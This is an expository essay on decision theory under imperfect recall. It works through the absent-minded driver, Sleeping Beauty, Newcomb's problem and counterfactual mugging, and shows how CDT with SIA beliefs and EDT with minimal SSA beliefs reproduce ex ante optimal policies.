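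The credences depend on the policy the agent expects to follow. The driver can't work out how likely he is to be at the second junction until he knows how likely he was to continue at the first. A policy that meets Taylor's condition is therefore *ratifiable*, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to deviate. The driver's calculations for four policies illustrate this.

| Probability of continuing | Credence in first junction | Value of exiting now | Value of continuing now | Ex ante utility |
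|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 | 5/4 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 8/5 | 8/5 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the driver expects always to exit, he must be at the first junction. He would then rather continue, since he expects to exit at the next one and get home. If he expects always to continue, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either junction, and he would rather exit. The two acts are equally good only at p = 2/3, so this is the only policy that CDT with SIA ratifies here.

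At p = 2/3 the driver is indifferent, so CDT would also let him exit for certain or continue for certain on this occasion. It permits him to randomise in the optimal proportion but gives him no reason to prefer doing so. The 8/5 is higher than the 4/3 he expected in the bar because SIA weights runs by the number of junctions they contain, and runs that end at home or at the motel contain two, while those that end in the disastrous area contain only one. The CDT agent uses these values only to rank its acts, so the gap between 8/5 and 4/3 does not affect the theorem.

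### Why an optimal policy must pass the test

Before rescaling, the SIA-weighted advantage of continuing over exiting is

1 · (4 − 3p − 0) + p · (1 − 4) = 4 − 6p

which is exactly the slope of U(p). Taylor's proof shows that such a match holds in every memoryless Cartesian environment.

Suppose a policy π fails the condition, so that on some observation o it sometimes takes an action a although another action b has a higher weighted sum. Let the agent move a small probability ε from a to b on o and keep the rest of π unchanged. Let Δ(s) = Q(s, b) − Q(s, a) be the advantage of b over a in state s.

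Now let D(s) be the rate at which the agent's expected utility from s onwards changes as ε grows from zero. If s shows o, the agent's choice in s changes, and this adds Δ(s). Its choices in later states may change too, and these add the average value of D over the states to which π could lead next. So if s shows o,

D(s) = Δ(s) + the expected value of D(s′)

and if s shows anything else, the Δ(s) term is missing. At terminal states D is zero.

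To solve this equation, imagine that someone pays the agent Δ(s) every time it visits a state s showing o, while it goes on following the old policy π. The total that the agent can expect to collect from any state onwards obeys the same equation, so D(s) is equal to that total. Over a whole run the agent visits each state F(s) times on average, which gives

D(s₀) = Σ F(s) · Δ(s)

where the sum again runs over the states showing o. The left side is the rate at which ex ante utility changes. The right side is the SIA-weighted advantage of b over a, which is positive because b has the higher weighted sum. A small enough shift from a to b therefore raises ex ante utility, so π wasn't optimal. It follows that every optimal policy meets the condition.

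The argument works because it needs only small shifts. A shift in policy changes what the agent does on every occasion when it observes o, whereas a CDT agent considers changing its act on one occasion only. In the driver's case, raising the probability of continuing from p to p + ε changes his ex ante utility by exactly

(4 − 6p)ε − 3ε²

The first term adds up the effects of changing his act at each junction while he follows the old policy at the other. The second comes from the chance that the shift changes his act at both. CDT ignores that chance, but ε² shrinks much faster than ε, so for a small enough shift the first term determines whether the change is an improvement, unless that term is zero.

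The same proof shows why updating does no harm here. On observing o, a CDT agent rules out every state that doesn't show o. Those states also drop out of the formula for D(s₀), because changing what the agent does on o doesn't change its choices in them. If its act on o affects which of those states it reaches later, Q already includes that effect.

For Beauty's tickets, which cost c dollars and pay $1 on tails, the calculation is simpler still. Each of her three possible wakings has a visit frequency of 1/2, so the weighted sum for buying is

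½(−c) + ½(1 − c) + ½(1 − c) = 1 − 1.5c

which is the ex ante value of always buying. If she buys with probability q at each waking, her ex ante utility is q(1 − 1.5c), a straight line in q, with no ε² term. The SIA-weighted advantage of buying is its slope. If tickets cost 50 cents, the slope is 0.25 whatever q is, so CDT with SIA ratifies only the policy of always buying.

### An earlier proof, and why the beliefs have to count visits

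Piccione and Rubinstein proved the main part of this result in 1997, as a comment under Taylor's post points out. Another comment says that Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Absent-Minded Driver*, published the same year, also discusses how optimal policies are consistent with CDT and SIA.

In Piccione and Rubinstein's version, the decision maker consists of several "selves", one for each occasion of choice. Each self assumes that, whatever he does now, his "twin-self" will follow the original policy if asked to act again. A policy is *modified multiself consistent* if every action it takes with positive probability is at least as good as any alternative, given these assumptions and beliefs that match the long-run proportion of visits. This is Taylor's condition in different terms. Piccione and Rubinstein prove in their Proposition 3 that every optimal policy for a finite decision tree satisfies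 it. Taylor's environments also allow runs that return to the same state and have no fixed maximum length.

In the proof, SIA comes from differentiating the probability of a complete history, which is the product of the probabilities of everything that happens in it. If the agent takes the same action d times on the same observation, with probability p each time, the product contains the factor p^d, whose derivative is d · p^(d−1). Because of the multiplier d, a history with two such acts counts twice, once for each occasion on which the agent might have acted differently. In the driver's problem, the motel history contributes p² to ex ante utility and 2p to its slope. One p comes from varying his act at the first junction, and the other from varying it at the second.

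Minimal SSA loses this factor because it gives each history the same total weight, however many visits it contains. Piccione and Rubinstein call this rule "Z-consistency" and note that the optimal policy fails their test with these beliefs. At p = 2/3, a driver who follows minimal SSA has a credence of 2/3 in being at the first junction, instead of 3/5. Continuing is then worth 2/3 · 2 + 1/3 · 1 = 5/3 and exiting is worth 1/3 · 4 = 4/3, so he wants to abandon the optimal policy. CDT with minimal SSA ratifies only the policy of continuing with a probability of about 0.743. Its ex ante utility is about 1.316, slightly below the optimal 1.333.

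The loss can be larger. In another of their examples, which has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, a fair coin determines whether an agent faces a situation once or twice. Each time, someone offers the agent a deal that pays it $1.10 if this is the only occasion and costs it $1 if this is one of two. With minimal SSA beliefs, the agent gives each side of the coin a credence of 1/2 and accepts, because it expects to gain 5 cents. It accepts every time, so it either gains $1.10 or loses $2, each with probability 1/2, and loses 45 cents on average. With SIA beliefs, it gives a credence of 1/3 to this being the only occasion, and declines.

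Piccione and Rubinstein did not regard their proposition as a full solution to the driver's problem. It assumes that the driver's choice now doesn't change his choice at the other junction. One could equally assume that he would adopt the same rule there, and with the same beliefs, that assumption leads to a choice that conflicts with his original plan. They found both assumptions intuitively appealing but neither universally valid. They also suggested that expected utility might not apply here. In Leonard Savage's account of decision theory, the possible states of the world don't depend on what the agent does, but whether the driver is at the second junction depends on what he did at the first.

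This last doubt matters for whether passing the test shows that a policy is rational. It does not affect the mathematics, which takes the policy as given and determines whether an agent who expects to follow it would deviate. Someone who rejects the causal assumption can therefore accept the theorem and still think that the driver should reason in some other way.

The result also resembles one about games if we treat the multiple selves as players who share a single payoff. A policy that passes the test is then an equilibrium, because no self can do better by changing only its own act. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends this approach to games with several real players and shows that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind.

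### Exactly which policies CDT with SIA permits

Taylor's theorem shows that optimal policies are among those that CDT with SIA permits. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe the permitted policies exactly. They work with finite decision trees, in which ex ante utility is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities. Let Fr(o) be the expected number of times the agent observes o, and let EU(a | o) be the causal expected utility of action a, with SIA credences rescaled to sum to 1. Then the partial derivative of ex ante utility with respect to the probability of a on o is

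∂U/∂π(a | o) = Fr(o) · EU(a | o)

This is the identity from Taylor's proof, applied to one action at a time and with the total visit frequency taken out as a factor. Tewolde and colleagues attribute it to Piccione and Rubinstein and to a 2022 working paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer, *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?*

The derivative treats each probability as a free variable, but a policy has to respect some constraints. No probability can be negative, and the probabilities of the actions available on each observation must sum to 1. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions are the standard first-order test for a maximum under constraints like these. Here they require that for each observation o there is a number λ such that

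- ∂U/∂π(a | o) = λ for every action a that the policy sometimes takes on o, and
- ∂U/∂π(a | o) ≤ λ for every other action.

The agent could gain by moving a little probability from an action in use to any action that had a larger derivative, whether or not that action was already in use.

Tewolde and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that a policy is open to CDT with SIA if and only if it is a KKT point of the problem of maximising ex ante utility. The identity shows that, for any observation that occurs with positive probability, the derivatives are the causal expected utilities multiplied by the same positive number, Fr(o), so the actions with the largest derivatives are also the ones CDT ranks highest. If an observation never occurs under the policy, all of its derivatives are zero, so the KKT conditions hold there automatically, and the CDT test imposes no requirement either.

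If the driver continues with probability c and exits with probability e, then U = 4ce + c². The derivative with respect to c is 4e + 2c, and with respect to e it is 4c. At c = 2/3 and e = 1/3, both equal 8/3, which is the driver's expected number of junctions, 5/3, multiplied by the 8/5 he expects from either act. In Beauty's bet with 50-cent tickets, the derivatives for buying and refusing differ at the optimum, where she already buys with probability 1 and the probability can't go any higher.

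A polynomial always reaches a maximum on a closed and bounded set of policies, so every finite problem of this kind has an ex ante optimal policy, and therefore at least one policy that CDT with SIA ratifies. But the KKT conditions depend only on first derivatives, so a policy can meet them without being optimal, even among nearby policies. Taylor calls policies that meet these conditions "locally optimal", which can only mean optimal to first order.

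### What the first-order test is good for

Taylor was partly looking for a practical way to find good policies, since UDT doesn't give a very direct one. For finite trees, deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected utility is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. A policy that passes the CDT test is easier to search for, because the derivatives show which way to adjust the current policy.

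*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both approaches on 61 problems, some of which model an agent that can't tell whether it is acting in a test simulation or in the real world. Gurobi, a commercial solver, was used to find a policy and prove that it was the best. It finished on about 28% of the problems. Methods that only follow derivatives to a KKT point finished on 72% to 98%, depending on the method. On the problems for which the main results report a finished Gurobi run, these methods reached the same expected utility as Gurobi. On one tree with about 13,000 nodes, Gurobi took over four minutes and the fastest of the other methods took less than a second. The matching utilities are encouraging, but they come from the smaller problems, and an agent that follows derivatives has no guarantee of settling on the policy UDT would choose.

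## How can a causal reasoner one-box or pay in counterfactual mugging?

A CDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because its choice comes too late to change the prediction. But suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running a detailed simulation of the agent, and fills the opaque box according to which boxes the simulated agent takes. The simulated agent sees the same two boxes and has the same thoughts as the real one, so neither can tell which of them it is. An agent facing the boxes may therefore be the simulated one, in which case its choice causally determines what goes into the opaque box.

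On this reading, Newcomb's problem is a memoryless Cartesian environment in which the agent acts twice on the same observation, as the absent-minded driver does at his two junctions. One-boxing is the ex ante optimal policy, so by Taylor's theorem a CDT agent with SIA beliefs can one-box.

### Origins of the simulation reading

*Dude, it's like you read my mind*, published by the computer scientist Aaronson in November 2005, presented the idea as a way to take one box and still believe that the future doesn't affect the past. Aaronson points out that a person could base the choice on anything, such as whether the letters in some childhood memories add up to an odd number. A predictor that reliably forecasts the choice must therefore be able to forecast everything else about the person. Aaronson calls such a task "you-complete", and concludes that the predictor must be running what amounts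 to another copy of the person. People can't tell whether they are the copy by pinching themselves, because the copy does the same.

Neal (2006) makes the same argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He reports that he had written a paper on it twenty years earlier, which the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected, and that Aaronson and a blogger called "Count Iblis" had since thought of it independently. Neal thinks Newcomb's problem illustrates a danger of fantastic thought experiments. People grant that the predictor can measure and simulate a brain, which is far beyond present technology, but still reason as if they could be sure they are not the simulation.

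Neal also uses the idea against the argument that a friend who can see into the opaque box would always advise taking both. If the agent is the copy, the friend may not be there. Neal says a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise taking one box, but this holds only if the friend might be simulated too. A friend who was certain of being in the real world would know something the agent doesn't, and would still recommend both boxes.

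Neither Aaronson nor Neal works out how confident the agent should be that it is the copy. The exact credence hardly matters in Newcomb's problem, since any credence above 1 in 1,001 makes one-boxing the better choice. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) gives the general rule for these credences and extends the approach to transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging.

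### Newcomb's problem with a perfect simulation

Every run of the problem contains one choice by the copy and one by the real agent, so SIA gives each a credence of 1/2. If the agent is the copy, taking one box makes the real agent $1,000,000 richer, whatever the real agent goes on to do. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. As Cooper and colleagues calculate, one-boxing is therefore better by

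½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

The agent makes this choice twice per run, so multiplying by the visit frequency of 2 gives $999,000, the ex ante difference between a policy of one-boxing ($1,000,000) and a policy of two-boxing ($1,000).

The match also holds for an agent that randomises. If the copy and the real agent each take one box with probability p, independently of each other, Aaronson shows that the expected payoff simplifies to

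1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

This is a straight line with a slope of 999,000. One-boxing has the higher causal expected utility whatever policy the agent expects to follow, so it is the only ratifiable policy under CDT with SIA.

FDT also recommends one-boxing, but an FDT agent treats its decision as fixing both the prediction and the real choice. Cooper and colleagues point out that in the simulation reading, the agent controls only one of them. That agent takes one box because it doesn't know whether it controls the prediction or the real choice, and the prediction matters a thousand times more.

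### A predictor that is right 75% of the time

To model a less accurate predictor, Cooper and colleagues have it toss a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box with probability 1/2. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated copy takes one box. The box is full 75% of the time for an agent that one-boxes and 25% for one that two-boxes. Before the predictor acts, the expected payoff is therefore $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing.

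The agent acts once on heads and twice on tails, so it is in Sleeping Beauty's position. It might be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the copy after tails. SIA gives each possibility a credence of 1/3.

The same odds can arise without the coin. Neal suggests that a predictor could run a very accurate simulation every time and still make mistakes because a careless assistant garbles some of the results. If the assistant reverses a quarter of the forecasts at random, the predictor is again right 75% of the time, but the agent's credences differ from those in the coin case.

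| | Predictor simulates on a coin toss | Predictor always simulates, assistant reverses 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in being the copy | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Gain from one-boxing if the agent is the copy | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Loss from one-boxing if the agent is real | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Causal gain from one-boxing | $332,667 | $249,500 |
| Choices per run, on average | 1.5 | 2 |
| Causal gain × choices per run | $499,000 | $499,000 |

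Both products equal the ex ante difference, $750,000 − $251,000, so an agent that doesn't know how the predictor makes its mistakes can reach the right verdict with either model. But the assistant's errors have to be unrelated to the agent's reasoning. Neal says that if the simulation itself went wrong whenever someone thought of a particular argument, a person who thought of that argument would have reason to expect to beat the predictor.

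With minimal SSA beliefs, the agent in the coin-toss model gives heads and tails 1/2 each and has a credence of only 1/4 in being the copy. It still one-boxes for these prizes, but would wrongly take both boxes for some others. If the transparent box held $400,000, one-boxing would be worth $750,000 ex ante and two-boxing $650,000. A CDT agent with minimal SSA beliefs would calculate its expected gain from one-boxing as ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $400,000, a loss of $50,000, and take both boxes. With SIA beliefs, it would expect to gain about $66,667 from one-boxing, and 1.5 times that gain equals the $100,000 difference between the two ex ante values.

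### Counterfactual mugging

If the coin lands heads, Omega can find out whether the agent would have paid the $100 after tails by running a copy of the agent, telling the copy that the coin landed tails, and asking it for the money. If the copy agrees to pay, Omega gives the real agent $10,000.

An agent that hears Omega's request is now either the real agent after tails or the copy after heads. Each situation occurs with probability 1/2, so SIA gives each a credence of 1/2. Paying gains $10,000 if the agent is the copy and loses $100 if it is real:

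½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

The agent faces the request exactly once per run, so this is also the ex ante value of paying. A CDT agent with these beliefs pays, even though it updates on everything it observes.

In Nesov's version Omega is perfectly honest, but in this translation it tells the copy something false about the coin. An agent that was certain Omega never lied, even to a simulation, could infer from the request that the coin had really landed tails, and would refuse to pay. Omega's honesty must therefore cover only what it says to the real agent.

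### Transparent Newcomb

The same method works when the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor shows a copy of the agent a full second box, and fills the real one only if the copy takes only that box. Both the copy and the real agent might therefore see a full box.

Here the agent's credences depend on the policy it expects to follow. Suppose it expects to take both boxes whenever the second is full. The predictor would then never fill the second box for the real agent, so an agent that sees it full must be the copy. The copy would rather abandon the plan and take only the second box, because that makes the real agent $1,000,000 richer.

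Now suppose the agent expects to take only the second box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. When it sees a full box, it considers itself equally likely to be the copy or the real agent. If it is the copy, taking both boxes would leave the real agent with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, so one-boxing gains $999,000. If it is the real agent, one-boxing loses $1,000. The expected causal gain from one-boxing is therefore $499,000, so the agent has no reason to deviate.

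Let q be the probability of taking one box on seeing a full one. The ex ante utility is

U(q) = 1,000 + 1,000,000q − 1,000q²

At q = 1 the slope is 998,000, the causal gain multiplied by the two occasions when the agent sees a full box. The slope is positive for every q from 0 to 1, so CDT with SIA ratifies only one-boxing on a full box.

### Updating on an observation while doubting it

In these last two problems, the agent has to take an observation into account without fully believing it. It must see a million dollars and still be unsure whether the money is there. Abram Demski, who pointed out this requirement, argues that the usual way of drawing decision problems doesn't allow for such doubt.

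An agent's beliefs can be represented as a Bayes net, a graph whose nodes stand for facts and whose arrows show how the probability of each fact depends on others. In transparent Newcomb, one node might stand for whether the second box is full. An agent that sees a full box sets this node to "full" and revises its other beliefs. It is then certain that the box is full, so it can't consider the possibility that it is looking at a simulated box while the real one is still empty.

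In a memoryless Cartesian environment, updating rules out only the states that don't produce the observation. An agent that sees a full box can rule out facing a real, empty one, but it can't rule out being the copy. Demski thinks one could probably repair the Bayes-net treatment, and adding a node for whether the agent is the copy seems an obvious way to start. But he thinks the memoryless environment represents the agent's uncertainty more naturally.

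A UDT agent pays Omega even if it is sure the coin landed tails, because it still gives weight to the heads branch. The CDT agent with SIA beliefs pays because it hasn't ruled out heads.

### What the copy has to want

The calculations so far assume that the copy can't tell it is a copy. If simulated boxes had a visible mark, the agent could take one box when it saw the mark and both when it didn't, and leave with $1,001,000. The predictor would then be wrong, so an accurate predictor has to make sure its copy can't tell that it is being simulated.

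The calculations also assume that the copy cares how much money the real agent gets. Neal explicitly supposes that the copy has sympathy for the real agent, or that the agent had always meant to give the money to charity. One of Aaronson's readers objected that a simulator could decide what the copy's boxes contain after the copy had chosen. Aaronson replied that the simulated person's goal is still to maximise the real person's earnings, and that real boxes obey ordinary physical laws. In Taylor's environments the assumption is part of the definition, because the utility function scores the final outcome and applies every time the agent acts.

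*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) examines what happens when copies have other values. Armstrong presents the theory as a version of UDT for problems with self-locating uncertainty. The agent uses the ordinary probability of each possible world, treats its copies' decisions as linked to its own, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. The agent doesn't need to assign probabilities to which copy it is.

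His main example is a coupon that costs £x and pays £1 if Sleeping Beauty's coin lands tails. For the selfish cases, it helps to imagine that the experimenters create people instead of waking one person repeatedly. On tails they create two people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except in name. On heads they create only one of them, with equal chances for each.

| What Beauty cares about | Value of always buying | She buys below |
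|---|---|---|
| A cause outside herself, or her copies' total welfare | ½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) | 67p |
| Her copies' average welfare | ½(−x) + ½(1 − x) | 50p |
| Only herself, counting whoever exists on heads as herself | ½(−x) + ½(1 − x) | 50p |
| Only herself, counting only the person named Sleeping Beauty | ¼(−x) + ½(1 − x) | 67p |

Armstrong calls a limit of 67p "SIA-like" and a limit of 50p "SSA-like", because someone whose credence in tails was 2/3 or 1/2, respectively, would be expected to pay up to those prices. If Beauty cares about the average welfare of her copies and eight other people, her limit rises to about 64p, and it approaches 67p as the number of other people grows.

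The beliefs a CDT agent needs to match these choices therefore depend on what it values. If it cares about total welfare, it needs SIA, as before. If it cares about average welfare and treats its own coupon's full gain or loss as the change in the average, it needs minimal SSA. If it instead counts the coupon's real effect on the average, SIA works. On tails, one coupon raises the average by ½(1 − x), so the agent weighs ⅔ × ½(1 − x) against ⅓ × x and stops buying at 50p. Taylor's theorem covers this case because the copies still share one utility function.

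Selfish copies don't share one, since each wants the money for itself, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A selfish CDT agent matches the last row of the table if it has SIA beliefs, and the third row if it has minimal SSA beliefs.

In Newcomb's problem, no belief rule can make a selfish CDT agent take one box if the copy is also selfish and gets nothing whichever boxes it takes. By one-boxing, the agent gains nothing if it is the copy and loses $1,000 if it is real. Two-boxing is therefore better unless the agent is certain that it is the copy, in which case it is indifferent. Under Armstrong's theory, selfish agents would still take one box because they treat their choices as linked. The real agent gets $1,000,000 if both take one box and $1,000 if both take two, and the copy gets nothing either way.

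Armstrong concedes that a causal decision theorist could object to the principle behind his verdicts on selfish agents, because linking the decisions seems to bring in evidential reasoning. He suggests treating the principle as a deal that every selfish agent would want all the others to follow. That may be a good reason to sign the deal in advance, but it doesn't give a selfish CDT agent a causal reason to one-box once it faces the boxes.

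### Does a predictor have to simulate the agent?

The first comment under Aaronson's post questions whether predicting someone requires a complete emulation, since the predictor needs to forecast only one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Another reader doubts that people, whose computing power is limited, can base a decision on an arbitrary aspect of their experience. The first commenter later adds that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could just check whether a person knew it and accepted it.

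Aaronson answers that he is *defining* a complete emulation as anything that can predict the person's behaviour. This settles the matter by stipulation, without showing that the emulation would have experiences an agent could mistake for its own. Neal relies instead on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. He puts the burden of proof on his opponents, who he thinks should at least hint at how anyone could predict so accurately without simulation or backward causation.

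Neal's challenge is reasonable for a predictor that is almost never wrong about anyone, but much less convincing for weaker ones. An EDT agent will one-box even if the forecasts are only slightly better than chance, and a short questionnaire might be enough to make forecasts that accurate.

Cooper and colleagues offer a reply that doesn't require a simulation. Perhaps whether an agent should identify with something depends only on how that thing behaves or functions. If so, an agent that believes the prediction will match its own act exactly should treat the prediction as if it were an exact copy, and allow that it might itself be an entity in the predictor's mind.

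This extends the method to many more predictors, but it changes what the credences mean. An agent that is sure that it is conscious and that a questionnaire score is not has good evidence that it isn't the score. If it still gives a credence of 1/2 to being the prediction, that credence can't be an ordinary belief about where the agent is, and works more like a weight that makes its causal calculation agree with the ex ante one. The reply is also most convincing when the prediction matches the act exactly, and some predictions depend on an agent's policy in ways that no set of copies could reproduce.

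## Can EDT reach the same policies, and with which beliefs?

An EDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem without having to suppose that it might be a simulated copy. But it needs self-locating beliefs when it can make the same observation more than once, because the evidence an act provides may depend on the agent's location. For example, exiting is good news for the absent-minded driver if he is at the second junction and bad news if he is at the first.

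Caspar Oesterheld replied to Taylor's theorem with a matching result for EDT. In a memoryless Cartesian environment, EDT with minimal SSA beliefs permits every ex ante optimal policy. The beliefs have to change along with the decision theory, because EDT with SIA can reject the optimal policy, and so can CDT with minimal SSA.

### Oesterheld's argument

Suppose an EDT agent expects to follow a policy π, observes o, and considers an act a, which may be a lottery such as "continue with probability 2/3". The agent treats doing a now as evidence that it does a every time it observes o. Oesterheld assumes that the agent learns nothing about its acts on other observations, so those stay as π prescribes. We write π[o→a] for the resulting policy.

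Let h be a complete history, n(h) the number of times o occurs in it, and P(o) the probability that o occurs at least once. Minimal SSA splits each history's rescaled probability equally among these occurrences, so the agent's credence that it is at one particular occurrence in h is

P(h | π[o→a]) / P(o) × 1/n(h)

Wherever the agent stands in h, the history ends with the same utility u(h). There are n(h) places where it might be standing, each with a factor of 1/n(h), so when the agent adds them up the n(h) cancels. The expected utility of a is

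EU(a | o) = 1/P(o) × Σ P(h | π[o→a]) · u(h)

where the sum runs over histories that contain o.

This is almost the ex ante utility of π[o→a]. P(o) is the same for every act, because what the agent would do on o can't affect anything until o has occurred. For the same reason, histories without o keep their probabilities whichever act the agent considers, and they add a fixed amount C to ex ante utility. So

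U(π[o→a]) = P(o) · EU(a | o) + C

So the act that EDT ranks highest on o maximizes ex ante utility while the rest of the policy stays fixed. An optimal policy therefore prescribes an act that EDT ranks highest on every observation that can occur, because otherwise the agent could raise ex ante utility by replacing the act.

Taylor's proof for CDT covers only small changes to a policy because it matches slopes, whereas Oesterheld's equation matches whole values, so the EDT agent correctly compares any two policies that differ on a single observation, however large the difference. In a problem with only one observation, EDT with minimal SSA permits all the ex ante optimal policies and only those. With several observations, it can also permit worse policies.

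The driver's problem has one observation. Let p again be his probability of continuing. The trips that end at home or at the motel pass two junctions each, so he splits their probabilities in half:

EU(p) = (1 − p) · 0 + (½ + ½) · p(1 − p) · 4 + (½ + ½) · p² · 1 = 4p − 3p²

This is the formula for ex ante utility that he would have used in the bar, with its maximum at p = 2/3.

The agreement in this case had been found before. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe it in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to commentators on their original paper. Grove and Halpern had compared the driver's valuations before and during the trip. With SIA beliefs, he values the optimal plan at 4/3 in the bar, before he leaves, and at 8/5 on the road. At a junction he would therefore turn down an offer of 4/3 to abandon the trip, although in the bar he had thought that amount fair and had known that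 he would reach a junction. Grove and Halpern found that the two valuations agree if he has minimal SSA beliefs.

### Wei Dai's objection

In his first version, Oesterheld left out the division by P(o). Wei Dai objected that the weights then did not sum to 1, so the result was not an expected utility. If o occurs in half of all runs, for example, the weights sum to 1/2. Wei Dai described the formula as partway between EDT and UDT, because it dropped the histories without o, as an updating agent does, but did not rescale the rest. Oesterheld agreed and added the division. The correction does not change the ranking of acts, because P(o) is the same for all of them.

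Wei Dai also asked what the splitting was for, since the agent divides each history's probability among several positions and then adds the parts together again. Oesterheld answered that it only makes the theory recognisable as EDT, which people traditionally expect to include self-locating beliefs. He conceded that the splitting is mathematically unnecessary, because an EDT agent with beliefs about which history it was in, but none about its position in that history, would make exactly the same choices. Minimal SSA therefore suits EDT mainly because it does not affect the agent's choices, whereas SIA supplies a multiplier that CDT would otherwise lack.

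### Counting a repeated choice once, twice or four times

Suppose an observation occurs n times in some history, and each occurrence brings a separate payoff. A policy that gains a dollar each time gains n dollars in that history. To choose as UDT does, an agent has to give that dollar n times the weight it would have in a history where the observation occurs once.

| | SIA gives the history a weight of n | Minimal SSA gives it a weight of 1 |
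|---|---|---|
| CDT changes one act | n × 1 = n | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| EDT changes all n acts | n × n = n² | 1 × n = n |

CDT with SIA and EDT with minimal SSA both multiply by n once. EDT with SIA multiplies by n twice, and CDT with minimal SSA doesn't multiply by n at all.

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) uses a bet on Sleeping Beauty's coin to show both errors. Each time Beauty wakes, she bets on heads or tails. A correct bet on heads pays L, and a correct bet on tails pays R. She wakes once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, so before the toss, always betting on heads has an expected value of L/2 and always betting on tails has an expected value of ½ × 2R = R. She should bet on heads if L is more than twice R.

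| | Value of backing heads | Value of backing tails | L = 5, R = 2 | L = 3, R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | L/2 | R | heads (5/2 against 2) | tails (3/2 against 2) |
| CDT+SIA | L/3 | 2R/3 | heads (5/3 against 4/3) | tails (1 against 4/3) |
| EDT+SSA | L/2 | R | heads (5/2 against 2) | tails (3/2 against 2) |
| EDT+SIA | L/3 | 4R/3 | tails (5/3 against 8/3) | tails (1 against 8/3) |
| CDT+SSA | L/2 | R/2 | heads (5/2 against 1) | heads (3/2 against 1) |

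At L = 5 and R = 2, EDT with SIA bets on tails and loses half a unit on average. Beauty's credence of 2/3 in tails already accounts for the second waking, but she counts it again by doubling the payoff of 2, because her choice is evidence of what she does on the other day. She makes this mistake whenever L lies between 2R and 4R. At L = 3 and R = 2, CDT with minimal SSA bets on heads and also loses half a unit on average. It makes the wrong bet whenever L lies between R and 2R. Each mismatched pairing bets correctly in the example where the other fails, so a single successful bet is poor evidence that a pairing works in other cases.

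Double counting can also occur when Beauty receives one payment for all her wakings together. In a game devised by the philosopher James Shaw (2013), which Conitzer discusses, she wakes once on heads and four times on tails, and presses Left or Right each time. If she always presses Left, she gets $400 on heads and $100 on tails, which is worth $250 on average before the toss. If she always presses Right, she gets $200 either way. An EDT agent expects to press the same button every time, so it compares only these two cases. With SIA it gives heads a credence of 1/5, values Left at $160 and presses Right. With minimal SSA it values Left at $250 and presses Left.

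Shaw presents the game as a problem for thirders whether they follow EDT or CDT. As the table above shows, the EDT thirder fails because the payment on tails already covers all four wakings and SIA then weights it by four. A CDT thirder who expects to press the same button at every other waking also presses Right, but Conitzer attributes such failures to the difficulty of coordinating several choices, not to a mistaken credence.

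### Four ways to drive home

The absent-minded driver is a harder test than a bet, because his choice at the first junction affects whether he reaches the second. For a CDT driver, continuing is worth 4 − 3p more than exiting at the first junction and 3 less at the second. With SIA weights, these differences cancel at p = 2/3, as before.

With minimal SSA, his credence in the first junction is (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2, and his credence in the second is p/2. The advantage of continuing is then

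(1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) − 3p/2 = 4 − 6.5p + 1.5p²

which is zero at p = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.743. He continues too often because he gives too little weight to the second junction, where he ought to exit.

If he follows EDT, he compares values of p and supposes that he uses the same p at both junctions. Minimal SSA leads to 4p − 3p², as above. SIA weights each history by the number of junctions it contains and then divides by the expected total, 1 + p:

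[1 · (1 − p) · 0 + 2 · 4p(1 − p) + 2 · p²] / (1 + p) = (8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

The slope of this expression is zero when 3p² + 6p − 4 = 0, which gives p = (−3 + √21)/3, or about 0.528.

| Pairing | Probability of continuing | Ex ante utility, 4p − 3p² |
|---|---|---|
| CDT+SIA | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| EDT+SSA | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| CDT+SSA | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| EDT+SIA | 0.528 | 1.275 |

The numerator of the EDT+SIA expression is twice the ex ante utility, since both histories with a positive payoff contain two junctions. Near p = 2/3, a small reduction in p barely lowers the ex ante utility, but it also lowers the denominator, which is the expected number of junctions. The driver therefore improves his average payoff per junction by taking shorter trips, although he wants a high payoff per trip.

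### The dispute of 1997

Piccione and Rubinstein presented the driver as a paradox because his reasoning on the road seemed to overturn a plan that he had no new reason to doubt. He plans to continue with probability 2/3. At a junction his credence that it is the first is 3/5. They ask what he would now like to do if he could choose a new probability p for this junction and for any junction still ahead. His expected payoff is

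3/5 · (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 · (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

The maximum is at p = 1/3, where he expects 1.8 instead of 1.6 under his original plan. But if he made this revision at every junction, his trips would average only 1, compared with 4/3 under that plan.

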